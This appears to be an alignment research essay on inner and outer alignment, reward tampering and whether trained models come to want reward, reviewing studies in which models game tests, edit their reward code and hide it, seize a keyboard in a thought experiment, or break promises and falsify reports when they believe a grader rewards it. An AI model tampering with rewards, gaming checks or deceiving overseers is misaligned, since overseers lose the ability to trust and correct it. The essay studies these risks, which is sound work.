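The deceptive agent will behave well in training regardless of what it wants later, so it can have nearly any goal, including a very short one. The aligned agent's goal has to specify everything the designers care about. If training favors shorter programs, it therefore favors the deceptive agent. Kosoy replied that this explains failures when deployment differs from training, which her proposal was supposed to rule out.

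Cohen was defending a reward that, unlike the office assistant's stored number, was designed to be safe to maximize. A perfect training record doesn't show that the assistant wants high stored numbers, since other goals could have produced the same record. Even if developers could establish that it did want them, they would still have reason to worry.

### Bad behavior that scores well

Under a common rule, bad behavior is an outer failure if the training reward function, or a natural extension of it, would have scored it highly. It is an inner failure if the agent is an optimizer that deliberately chose the behavior to further its own goals. Any other bad behavior is just a robustness failure.

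Seizing the keyboard brings a 1, which suggests an outer failure, but that depends on how "score the summary" naturally extends to an office with no summary and no overseer, which the rule leaves undefined. Seizure scores 1 if the score is whatever number ends up in memory, and 0 if it is what the overseer would think. The assistant also seized the keyboard deliberately, to further its own goal, so the same act can satisfy both the outer and the inner clause.

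John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has tried to simplify this by defining inner alignment much more narrowly. He argues that if a system behaves badly, either the training objective scored that behavior highly, so outer alignment failed, or it didn't, so training failed to find the best-scoring behavior. In his view, an optimizer inside the network adds a separate problem only when it exploits that imperfect search. In a comment on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), he proposed reserving "inner alignment" for manipulation of an imperfect internal search. He attributed the other apparent cases to outer failures or to generalization failures that aren't specific to inner optimizers.

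By Wentworth's definition, the assistant's coup isn't an inner failure unless the assistant had also gamed its own training. One objection is that training can never include every situation, so nearly every problem that first appears in deployment would count as an outer failure. By Hubinger's own definition, an objective is outer-aligned if every policy that maximized it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be aligned. He always counts deception as an inner failure.

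### Generalizing "correctly"

The same ambiguity turned up in an exchange between Ngo and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 report argues that the easiest route to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. Ngo complained that Cotra and Cohen's group concentrated too much on models that want reward. Cotra replied that this case was plausible and also the best case, at least for a model that thinks strategically, so it was worth showing that even it ends badly. Ngo strongly disagreed that it was the best case, because a model might simply learn human values.

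Cotra admitted that "best case" was oversimplified. She meant that a model that comes to want reward is in some sense generalizing "correctly". The model might instead generalize "incorrectly" in a way that happens to be good for people.

Her quotation marks matter because a model that wants reward has generalized correctly from the numbers it received, but an overseer who typed those numbers to encourage good summaries would hardly call it correct. If the stored number is the base objective, the designers have to hope that inner alignment fails and that the model instead learns a goal that suits them.

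Cotra doesn't think developers should count on training to produce an AI with a benevolent goal. Her report considers a hypothetical AI named Alex that picks up such a goal early in training. Acting on it straightforwardly would sometimes get Alex less reward, for instance when a little manipulation would have impressed its raters. Training would then push Alex either to lose the goal or to stop acting on it. If Alex still had the goal at the end, it would probably have behaved exactly as a reward maximizer would throughout training, and developers couldn't tell from its behavior in the lab that they had been lucky. The argument depends on the raters rewarding bad behavior at least sometimes. If they never did, acting on the benevolent goal wouldn't reduce Alex's reward.

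### How much of this is about words?

Most of the disagreement is about which base objective people mean. Once they specify it, they should agree on whether the assistant matches it, and nobody in these exchanges thinks that matching the stored number would make seizing the terminal acceptable. Wentworth said that his own argument would work just as well with "silly beans" in place of "inner alignment". Hubinger has conceded that the 2019 definitions were precise only for models that are optimizers, and that he and others went on to use the terms more broadly.

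*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later post, shifts the meaning further by describing inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that developers can trust them in situations nobody can check. The office assistant fails that test because it always wrote good summaries for the sake of the number. Calling it inner-aligned will therefore seem absurd to someone who has this meaning in mind, though obvious to someone thinking of the selection criterion.

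Settling the terminology still leaves at least one hard engineering question, which is how to make an agent understand its reward without being drawn to control it. Keeping the agent's estimates rough across the board would not help much, because an assistant must predict the overseer's reactions well to write good summaries, and it can use similar knowledge to work out what the keyboard can do. The agent would have to be wrong only about tampering, and stay wrong as it learned more.

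A designer could also separate what the agent predicts from what it values. Byrnes's dilemma depends on the assumption that one function does both, so that an agent which expects a 1 from the keyboard is attracted to it. Current-RF optimization separates the two, but an agent built that way no longer tries to maximize the reward it will receive.

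## Would inner alignment be enough if the reward were perfect?

Every agent so far could exploit a gap between its reward and what its designers wanted. The natural remedy is a better reward. If the reward were perfect and the agent optimized it, alignment would seem to be solved. Anything that raised the reward would be something the designers wanted. The agent could then predict its reward exactly without finding any bad plan attractive, so Byrnes's Catch-22 would not arise.

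Even perfect scores may be too expensive to use directly. If the right score for a contract summary took a panel of lawyers a week, developers could collect a few hundred scores, train a reward model to imitate the panel, and let the assistant learn from that model. An assistant that can plan might then look for actions that the reward model overrates. Similarly, when researchers adjust an image until a classifier gives it the highest possible score for "dog", the result isn't a picture of a dog. Developers could correct the errors they notice by collecting more scores from the panel, unless the first error the assistant exploits lets it stop them from doing so.

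A defender of the hopeful view can fairly reply that the flaw was in the reward model. So suppose the overseer scores every summary with perfect accuracy, instantly and for free.

### Two meanings of a perfect reward

"Perfect" could mean that the signal has been right every time so far. It could also mean that the reward function gives the right number in every situation the agent could bring about, including those in which the agent controls the channel. Write r(s) for the number that arrives in situation s, and v(s) for the rating the designers would give if they knew all the facts. A perfect record means that

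r(s) = v(s) for every situation s that has occurred in training

and a perfect reward function means that

r(s) = v(s) for every situation s that the agent could reach.

Suppose the overseer has scored 100,000 summaries without a mistake. If the assistant locked the overseer out and typed its own scores, r would be 1 and v would be 0, but this has never happened, so it isn't among the 100,000. An agent that maximizes r would still choose it, because it compares all the situations it can reach, not just those it has already been in. Another 100,000 correct scores would not change that choice. The same problem applies to the camera pointed at Cohen's magic box, which has only been accurate so far, even though the box itself is always right.

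The textbook theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent cannot tamper with its rewards. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a real AI's rewards are stored on a computer in its environment, and the AI may be able to change that computer.

It may be impossible to build a reward function that is perfect everywhere. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues observe that even a board game's score has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors. They conclude that nobody can implement an abstract objective with complete fidelity, because some sequences of actions physically replace it. Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that even if a physical procedure reliably produces huge numbers when an AI does what people want,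 altering the equipment would produce higher ones. An agent that searches for the highest output and can affect enough of the world will therefore either alter the equipment or find something that produces an even higher output and also has nothing to do with what people want.

The argument doesn't cover an agent with too few ways to act. It is also weaker if the reward has a cap that honest work always reaches, although the agent could still want to make its reward more secure. Amodei and colleagues consider a cap useful against strategies that pursue enormous but unlikely rewards. But it wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt, and designers might have to cap the total reward, not just the reward per step. A combination of several rewards, such as different physical implementations of the same function, would be harder to hack than a single reward, unless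 some behavior corrupted them all.

Paul Christiano has suggested a weaker standard, which Turner reports in a footnote. The reward may differ from what people want, as long as the agent can't predict where. Random errors, such as an overseer sometimes typing 0.6 instead of 0.7, would be acceptable. The keyboard reward doesn't meet this standard, because an assistant that understands the keyboard can predict that controlling it would bring a 1 where the designers would give a 0. So a reward could meet the standard for a weak agent and stop meeting it as the agent learned more about the office.

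### Correcting the reward along the way

Perhaps the reward needn't be perfect from the start if people can keep improving it. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed something like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A neural network would choose which measurements to reward based on the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would then be fine-tuned according to how satisfied the user was. Silver has said that if such a system started to fill the world with paperclips, it would detect people's distress and change its behavior.

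Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that the corrections are a signal too. An AI could raise the user's step count by attaching their tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward also includes signs of happiness and distress, the AI can get a higher score by forcing people to show happiness and hide distress.

The correction may also come too late. A bad score trains an agent not to repeat a plan, which doesn't help if the plan was to edit the reward function or to copy itself out of the laboratory. Byrnes accepts that the usual cycle of training an agent, finding a problem and changing the reward works well today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

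### Fines for tampering

Designers could try subtracting points for tampering. Suppose that control of the keyboard would raise the assistant's average score from 0.7 to 1 over 10,000 tasks, a gain of 3,000. The reward program deducts a fine F if it detects the attempt before the assistant has control, which happens with probability d. Leaving aside the risk of being switched off, the fine deters the assistant only if

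d × F > 3,000

If detection is certain, any fine above 3,000 is enough. If the assistant can cut the chance of detection to one in a thousand, the fine must exceed three million. If it can take control of the stored number before the deduction is made, d is zero and no fine is large enough. Turner adds that a penalty applies only during the few steps before the agent has control, while the benefits continue for as long as it keeps control. With 100,000 tasks ahead, the gain from the keyboard would be 30,000, so a fine large enough for 10,000 tasks could be far too small.

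A fine might still be useful as training. Developers could catch the assistant tampering while it is weak, punish it, and hope that it comes to dislike tampering. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that it would instead come to dislike getting caught. The two lessons predict the same score in most training episodes:

| What happens | Score if tampering is bad | Score if getting caught is bad | Score the assistant receives |
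|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tampering that somebody notices | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tampering that nobody notices | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If the overseer catches every attempt, the last row never occurs and the training data fit both lessons equally well. Cohen's button for marking rewards as false had the same weakness. If the overseer misses some attempts, the data fit the wrong lesson better. Byrnes thinks perfect detection is impossible because the overseer would have to catch even borderline cases, such as an AI leaving out something barely worth mentioning.

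Developers could also stage fake opportunities to tamper, known as honeypots, and punish the AI whenever it takes one. Byrnes compares this to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. One day, during a riot, he finds the guards dead, the front door open, and a bus outside about to leave for a country that won't extradite him. He gets on, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him from wanting to be free. Byrnes recommends using honeypots to check an AI's motives, but not to fix them. Amodei and colleagues suggest similar "trip wires" that stop an agent as soon as it exploits a planted weakness, but warn that a capable agent might recognize them and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

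Byrnes argues that training can favor "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" over the simpler lesson "follow the rules", because simplicity matters only when both lessons earn equal reward, and any unnoticed violation that earns reward gives the first lesson an advantage. Existing game-playing systems can already learn exceptions like this, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

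The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made a better objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. He argued that overseers with AI assistants only have to be good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them, which is a much lower bar than perfection, though still quite a high one. This resembles Christiano's standard for the reward. Shah also complained that Byrnes credits hostile AIs with perfect abilities while assuming that helpful ones have flaws.

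Byrnes conceded that AI assistants might stop an agent from progressing from minor evasions to serious ones. But he maintained that being rewarded for a few evasions could still make an AI want to escape control, even if it never got the chance, much as a child who enjoys being high up on a play structure may want to go to outer space. If he is right, Shah's overseers could keep an AI well-behaved without making it share their goals. Byrnes's argument is mostly about AIs whose abilities come from reinforcement learning, and he doesn't think it describes the models that companies had trained on human ratings up to mid-2025.

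### Rewards that depend on plans and thoughts

For agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, Amodei and colleagues suggest penalizing a bad plan before the agent carries it out. Designers can't control the reward once the agent has replaced the reward function, but they can "give negative reward for planning to replace the reward function". Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict.

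Current-RF optimization, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists among the ways to remove an agent's incentive to tamper, builds a similar check into how the agent makes choices. Amodei and colleagues instead suggest applying the check through the reward, which is what the office assistant wants. To the assistant, losing points for a plan to seize the keyboard is therefore just another penalty. The assistant may be more likely to receive this penalty, because it has to think of the plan before carrying it out, but it still has a reason to hide its thoughts or accept a small loss for a large gain. Penalizing plans looks more promising as a way to shape an agent's goals before it comes to want reward.

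Byrnes hopes for this second use. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behavior and the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist, including those for language models, where a reward model scores the model's text. Curiosity rewards are an exception, but he thinks they make alignment harder. He is more interested in the human brain's reward system, which he believes takes some of a person's thoughts as input.

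In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (December 2025), Byrnes imagines being offered a button that would hurt aliens too far away to ever affect him. Nobody would catch him, but he wouldn't want to press it, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. An AI with a behaviorist reward would have no such reaction, since its reward function can't register anything that far away.

Byrnes uses a spider to explain how this might work. Evolution could build a reward function that responds when a big spider is in view, but not one that directly detects an unseen spider nearby. An ordinary learner would soon discover that closing its eyes makes the bad feeling stop. Suppose instead that the brain trains a detector on moments when a spider is visible, and the detector also responds to thoughts about spiders. If the brain stops updating the detector when no spider is in view, the detector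 won't be trained to ignore unseen spiders. It will keep producing a real negative reward whenever the person believes one is near. Byrnes thinks compassion works in a broadly similar way, with a detector that learns from people who are physically present and then responds to thoughts about people who aren't.

This design would train a detector for thoughts of tampering only on cases where developers know exactly what happened. The AI would then lose reward for thinking about tampering whether or not anyone noticed the act, so undetected tampering would not teach it that tampering increases its reward.

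But the detector could be wrong too. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" describes an imperfect reward based on the agent's thoughts just as well. Getting away with it would then include faking whatever internal pattern the detector classifies as sincere. Byrnes partly agreed and said he hoped to write more about whether the argument fails for some rewards of this kind.

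Freezing the detector also has a drawback. Training for too long makes an agent's motives fit the reward so closely that they include its errors. But if training stops too early, the motives depend on accidents of the agent's history, and it may be unclear how they apply to unfamiliar situations. Byrnes has no neat solution, and he thinks stopping all updates to an agent's desires after a set time would be too crude.

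Amodei and colleagues also suggest the reverse approach of training an agent so that it can't understand how its reward arises. That seems more practical for a cleaning robot than for an AI whose job requires it to understand computers.

In an exchange about designing goals that are safe to maximize, Byrnes asked why anyone who had turned the perfect motivation into working code would use it as a reward, when they could delete the reinforcement learning and give the motivation directly to the AI's planner. He wrote in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that the problem still has no good solution and that people think too narrowly about what a reward function could look like.

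### What the outer half has to cover

The office assistant is not a counterexample to the two-part scheme. Hubinger's test for outer alignment is based on the policies that maximize an objective, so a number that the agent can edit fails the test, however accurate that number has been.

This defense depends entirely on outer alignment. The reward can be wrong in some situations, but the designers must find the situations where it is highest acceptable, including any in which the agent has interfered with the reward. If Turner's argument about physical rewards is correct, no reward stored in a real computer can meet this condition once the agent is capable enough. Inner alignment to such a reward would then only make the agent exploit the flaw more reliably.

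The scheme could still work if the objective is what the reward function describes rather than the number it outputs. Turner reports that Hubinger has privately offered a definition like this. Suppose a trainer watches a robot through a window and presses a reward button whenever the robot reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The designers want a robot that cares about gold coins. A convincing video screen in place of the window could fool the trainer, but a robot that cares about gold coins has no reason to install one. In a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his view, he agrees that the trainer technically doesn't have to be impossible to fool. In practice, he expects the trainer would need more data to rule out a robot that also cares about silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

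Even with an outer-aligned objective, inner alignment may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. It isn't necessary because a safe system could have many other goals. An exact computer copy of a very ethical person, for example, would have many private aims but would probably still not cause a catastrophe. An AI could also have the right goal and pursue it badly, so inner alignment isn't sufficient either. If an AI removed the oxygen from the atmosphere to prevent corrosion, overlooking that people breathe it, the result would be as deadly as if it had meant to kill them.

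This suggests replacing inner alignment with a requirement on behavior, which wouldn't require developers to know a policy's goals. Developers would first find a way to score complete policies so that any policy with a nearly perfect score is acceptable. They would then find a policy that scores nearly perfectly, including in rare situations that never came up in training. A policy that behaves well until it can seize the keyboard would get a bad score, because the score includes what it does afterward.

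The score has to come from a model of the world, however, and the model could be wrong. One measure of its error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its real probability. If this distance is 1% for a policy that has no chance of causing a catastrophe in the model, the real chance is at most 1%. But the distance has to be small for the situations that this policy would bring about. A small average error in ordinary situations isn't enough, because a policy that can tell the real world from the model might behave well only in the model.

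### Doing without a reward that is safe to maximize

Turner thinks that nobody needs such an objective. He argues that the two-part scheme replaces one hard problem with two extremely hard ones. Developers have to write down what they want so well that a superintelligence could maximize it safely, and then make an AI care about exactly that and nothing else. He suspects that either task could be harder than alignment itself. Researchers have not found a safe objective even for making diamonds, or for copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing else.

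In his view, a reward is a tool for changing a network, like a chisel, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws and would not want a dog that maximized them. What matters is which habits and motives the treats produce. (Whether training tends to produce a desire for the reward itself is a separate question.)

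If Turner is right, the reward for seizing the keyboard hardly matters. He points out that a superintelligent AI that didn't want further training could secretly turn off its own learning, and one that did want it could choose its own rewards. Developers should therefore focus on early and middle training, while the AI's values are still forming. An AI that already cared about good summaries would not want to enter the situations where its reward is wrong.

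He also warns that demanding good behavior in every conceivable situation could do damage. Suppose an AI cares about people, and its developers test it by making it falsely believe that someone outside the laboratory will die if it waits for permission to leave. It leaves to help, and they penalize it. The penalty may make it less likely to disobey, but it may also make it care less about people in danger.

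Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing the reward signals in his brain. By contrast, one woman who could stimulate an electrode in her own brain did so for days at a time and neglected her family and her hygiene. Turner concludes that people's values are inner alignment failures with respect to their own reward circuitry, and that this is a good thing. He counts this as about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds in favor of his view. That seems appropriately modest, since, as he acknowledges, brains differ from AI systems in many ways.

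One reader of the essay agreed that perfect grading is extremely hard and that rewards only shape a network. But the reader thought this made alignment harder, because it gives developers even less control over the result. Turner says the bottleneck is predicting how an AI will generalize from its rewards, and he concedes that developers can control a reward function much better than the values an AI learns from it.

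Errors in the reward would still matter while an AI's values are forming. If a diamond-making AI sometimes earned reward for making cubic zirconium, or for hiding a diamond from its evaluators, it might learn to value something other than diamonds. Turner's approach doesn't require the reward to be correct in every case, but it requires developers to know what an AI will learn to value from the rewards it gets.

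## Do trained AI systems come to want reward?

Turner's approach depends on what an AI learns to value from its rewards. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that the AI will probably not learn to value the reward itself. He says he believed the opposite during his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

### What a reward strengthens

A learning update strengthens the thinking that led to a rewarded action as well as the action itself. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people assume the agent must want it.

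Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash, cans and the movements of its own arm, so the update after each button press strengthens the computations it uses to recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. But it has never acted to get the button pressed, so training has never strengthened that motive. Turner therefore questions whether such a robot would seize the button.

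An agent can still come to want reward if it already thinks about reward when it acts. Someone eating pizza with friends might be thinking about the friends, or about how rewarding the pizza will be. Only the second thought, if the reward strengthens it, makes the person more likely to do things for the sake of reward. Turner thinks some people are like this to a degree, and he expects capable AIs to want reward weakly, but not as their main motive. He counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

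Some textbook theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually find the behavior that earns the most reward. He replies that these guarantees require the agent to try everything. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent trained under these conditions would eventually go and get it. Real agents don't explore like this, because an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

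An agent that already cares about trash also has a reason to leave the button alone. It can predict that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons, and that it would then pick up less trash. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out that such an agent might still take the button away from people so that nobody could change its values. That would be dangerous, but the agent wouldn't be doing it out of a desire for reward.

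Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. Developers use methods of this type to train language models. But Turner also said he had not yet analyzed agents that start out as pretrained language models, which seems to be the largest gap in the argument. The robot has no thoughts about the button for a reward to strengthen. But a language model has usually been pretrained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, so it can think about its grader from the start of its own reinforcement learning.

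### Does training select for reward-seekers?

The usual objection to Turner is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. He answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes but didn't produce people who aim to do so. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the mazes with red doors, agents that want doors and agents that want red things do as well as agents that want reward.

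Paul Christiano replied in the comments on the essay that an AI with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expected training to favor choosing for reward over time. He also thought humans were weak evidence, because a brain does much more than search for behavior that earns reward.

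In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden distinguished two cases. In the first, the reward differs from what the overseer wants only when the AI takes control of the scoring. If that never happens in training, an AI that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants to do the task. In the second, human raters constantly make small mistakes, so an AI can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will score highly. Cotra's argument about the hypothetical AI Alex depends on raters who make such mistakes. Accurate scores wouldn't make a reward-seeker safe, but developers still have a reason to score work accurately, because training favors wanting reward less when there are fewer mistakes to exploit.

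Christiano also doubted that limited exploration could make an agent prefer the task to the reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might come to like completing the task during its first few examples, and then become capable enough to avoid experiences that would change that preference. Some details of the training method could also favor a policy that earns slightly less reward.

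In his reply to Turner, Cohen returns to agents that have to learn new tasks as they act, like his player of unfamiliar video games. A habit of picking up trash doesn't help such an agent. It has to treat something it observes as evidence about its goal, and reward is the obvious candidate. Language models often don't see their reward while they act, but they may see test files, instructions and other clues about how they will be scored.

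Alex Mallen of Redwood Research generalizes the selection argument. A motive gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants reward outscores one that wants correct code whenever a test is wrong or the reward model has an odd preference. But an agent with some long-term goal may score just as well if it seeks reward now to gain influence later. An agent with a set of narrow habits that together cover everything the graders check may also do as well. Which of these agents training produces also depends on which motives it can most easily instill.

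### Why variety might matter

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait spreads when it goes along with success. Applied to training, its simplest form is

change in T̄ = Cov(w, T) / w̄

Here T is the level of the trait in an output, T̄ is its average over all the outputs the model might produce, w is the weight an update gives to that output, and w̄ is the average weight. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to get more weight.

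Suppose the office assistant thinks about the overseer's tastes in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.7. If each update weighted attempts in proportion to their reward, the 10% would rise to about 11.3% after one update and 62% after 20, even if the overseer never rewarded those thoughts directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation of this effect in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, not on a separate trait. The trait still spread when it was positively correlated with quality, and declined when the correlation was negative.

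The equation applies equally to an assistant that cares about good summaries, as long as caring about them also goes along with higher scores. Something else would have to make training favor wanting reward, and one possible reason is the variety of training tasks. Turner himself noted in 2022 that many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only its own task would strengthen each narrow habit.

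Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, whatever the task. It also has a narrow habit for each type of task, which it uses in 1 of every 10 attempts at that type. Both always earn full reward. If there is only one type of task, the habit earns 100 times as many rewards as thinking about the grader. With 100 types and the same total number of attempts, thinking about the grader earns as many rewards as any one habit, because it earns them on every type.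 With 1,000 types, it earns ten times as many. The calculation ignores that a strategy becomes more common as training strengthens it.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed toy model. In this model, the less likely an AI is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be for that reasoning to dominate by the end, but enough variety can always compensate for a low starting probability. If starting probability and training variety are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary where reasoning about reward comes to dominate is roughly a straight line. The essay presents this as a hypothesis about real training.

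Varied training doesn't by itself settle whether a system comes to want reward, because trying to do what the user wants also works on almost every task. Reward-seeking earns more reward only where the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants, so Finnveden's question about how often that happens still matters.

### Cheating without wanting reward

AI agents often cheat on tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers into their code or exploit the tests that check their work, sometimes after being told not to. In one set of results it cites, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggested that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that thinks it has found a clever solution may not care about its score.

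*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* shows how models can cheat without any sign of wanting reward. The researchers gave language models text versions of DeepMind's gridworlds and compared the reward each model observed with a hidden score for the intended task. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. In one game, a shortcut carried a penalty only while a supervisor was present. Models took it whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged about 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden score.

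The tomato game is the one that tests tampering, because stepping into a bucket makes every plant look watered. In this game, GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on observed reward but 3.4 on the intended task, which is consistent with using the bucket. One large Qwen model scored 5.0 on both. These scores don't show whether GPT-5-mini understood what the bucket did.

Good behavior could also be accidental. In a game about whether an agent resists being switched off, another Qwen model did very well on the hidden score, but it had mistaken the off-switch for an object to collect. When the game ended, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

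The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the observed reward in four of the games. Before training, these models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. In the supervisor game, training opened a gap between the two, and even the largest model reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Prompting the models to explore only delayed this. The models found the shortcut almost at once, kept getting rewarded for it, and never tried the safe route.

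The clearest evidence against a desire for reward comes from a boat-racing game. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion weights learned to step back and forth over one arrow, for an observed reward of about 22. A large Qwen model with no training on the game completed proper laps and got about 24. An agent that wanted the most reward would have had no reason to prefer stepping back and forth to completing laps. In another game, some small models learned to walk into deadly water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal and because dying early spared them the penalty for each further step. Reward strengthened what these models were already inclined to do, much as Turner describes.

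*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar exploitation in four "vulnerability games", one of which allowed reward tampering. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. This shows that training can teach a model to tamper when tampering increases its reward, but a model can learn this as a tactic for one game without coming to want reward.

### From small cheats to tampering

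A stronger test is whether a model tampers with its reward when training has never rewarded it for tampering. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the models a new task with access to the program that computed their reward.

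A model that had gone through the whole series changed that program in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered the checks that would have exposed the change. A model without this training never changed the program in 100,000 attempts. The tampering was real, though the setting was artificial, and it grew out of milder forms of cheating. But a model that consistently wanted reward, and understood how to get it, should have tampered far more often than about once in every 730 attempts.

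MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used more realistic training in 2025. They first trained a model on documents describing certain ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that had been used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing only those in which the cheats would work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hadn't discovered these cheats in its own training.

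The experimental model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code. Much of this other misbehavior would not have raised its score, so a desire for reward doesn't explain it well. The model may have learned something broader, such as that it was the kind of AI that breaks rules. Højmark and colleagues point to a partial remedy from this research. Telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable narrows the gap between what the developers say they want and what they reward.

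### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments directly measures whether a model acts for the sake of its score, but reading its reasoning can help. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. In its reasoning, a version of OpenAI's o3 decided to satisfy the grader, and it answered 4.

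But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of this even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. So at least some language models have the kind of thoughts that Turner's robot lacked, and these thoughts help them earn reward.

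Højmark and colleagues tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behavior. They couldn't just put the new belief in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize it as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

Instead, they trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages, written as if some false claim were true. The documents described what a grader or another authority preferred, but never showed AI models acting on those preferences, because the model might then have just copied the behavior.

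Their first attempts failed because a model could infer one party's preferences from another's. They had built one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that European law favored a certain way of writing code. The model inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and changed its code to match. A model that learns what its grader likes could likewise infer that its users want the same thing.

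To rule this out, the researchers set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader preferred a feature f and the developer preferred its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Most comparisons use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the raw rates, because a rate already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.

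The first features were harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which the researchers included as a control because they expected it to matter little. They applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

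On average, the later versions favored the grader more strongly, whichever authority it conflicted with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The later versions are therefore unlikely to have only been better at learning from the documents, since that should have widened every gap. The trend was clear on some tasks, including 100 short Python exercises, but weaker and mixed on others.

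Another experiment tested honesty. A model needed a tool to finish a coding task, but could get it only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The documents taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The researchers counted how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
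|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled in the early version and rose about 68-fold in the late version. The late version's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. In a second test, where a model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

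The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so the documents behind that figure did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then kept its promise 91% of the time. That is worrying in a different way, because a developer could see excellent behavior from this model in any test where it thought somebody was grading honesty.

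### How far the result goes

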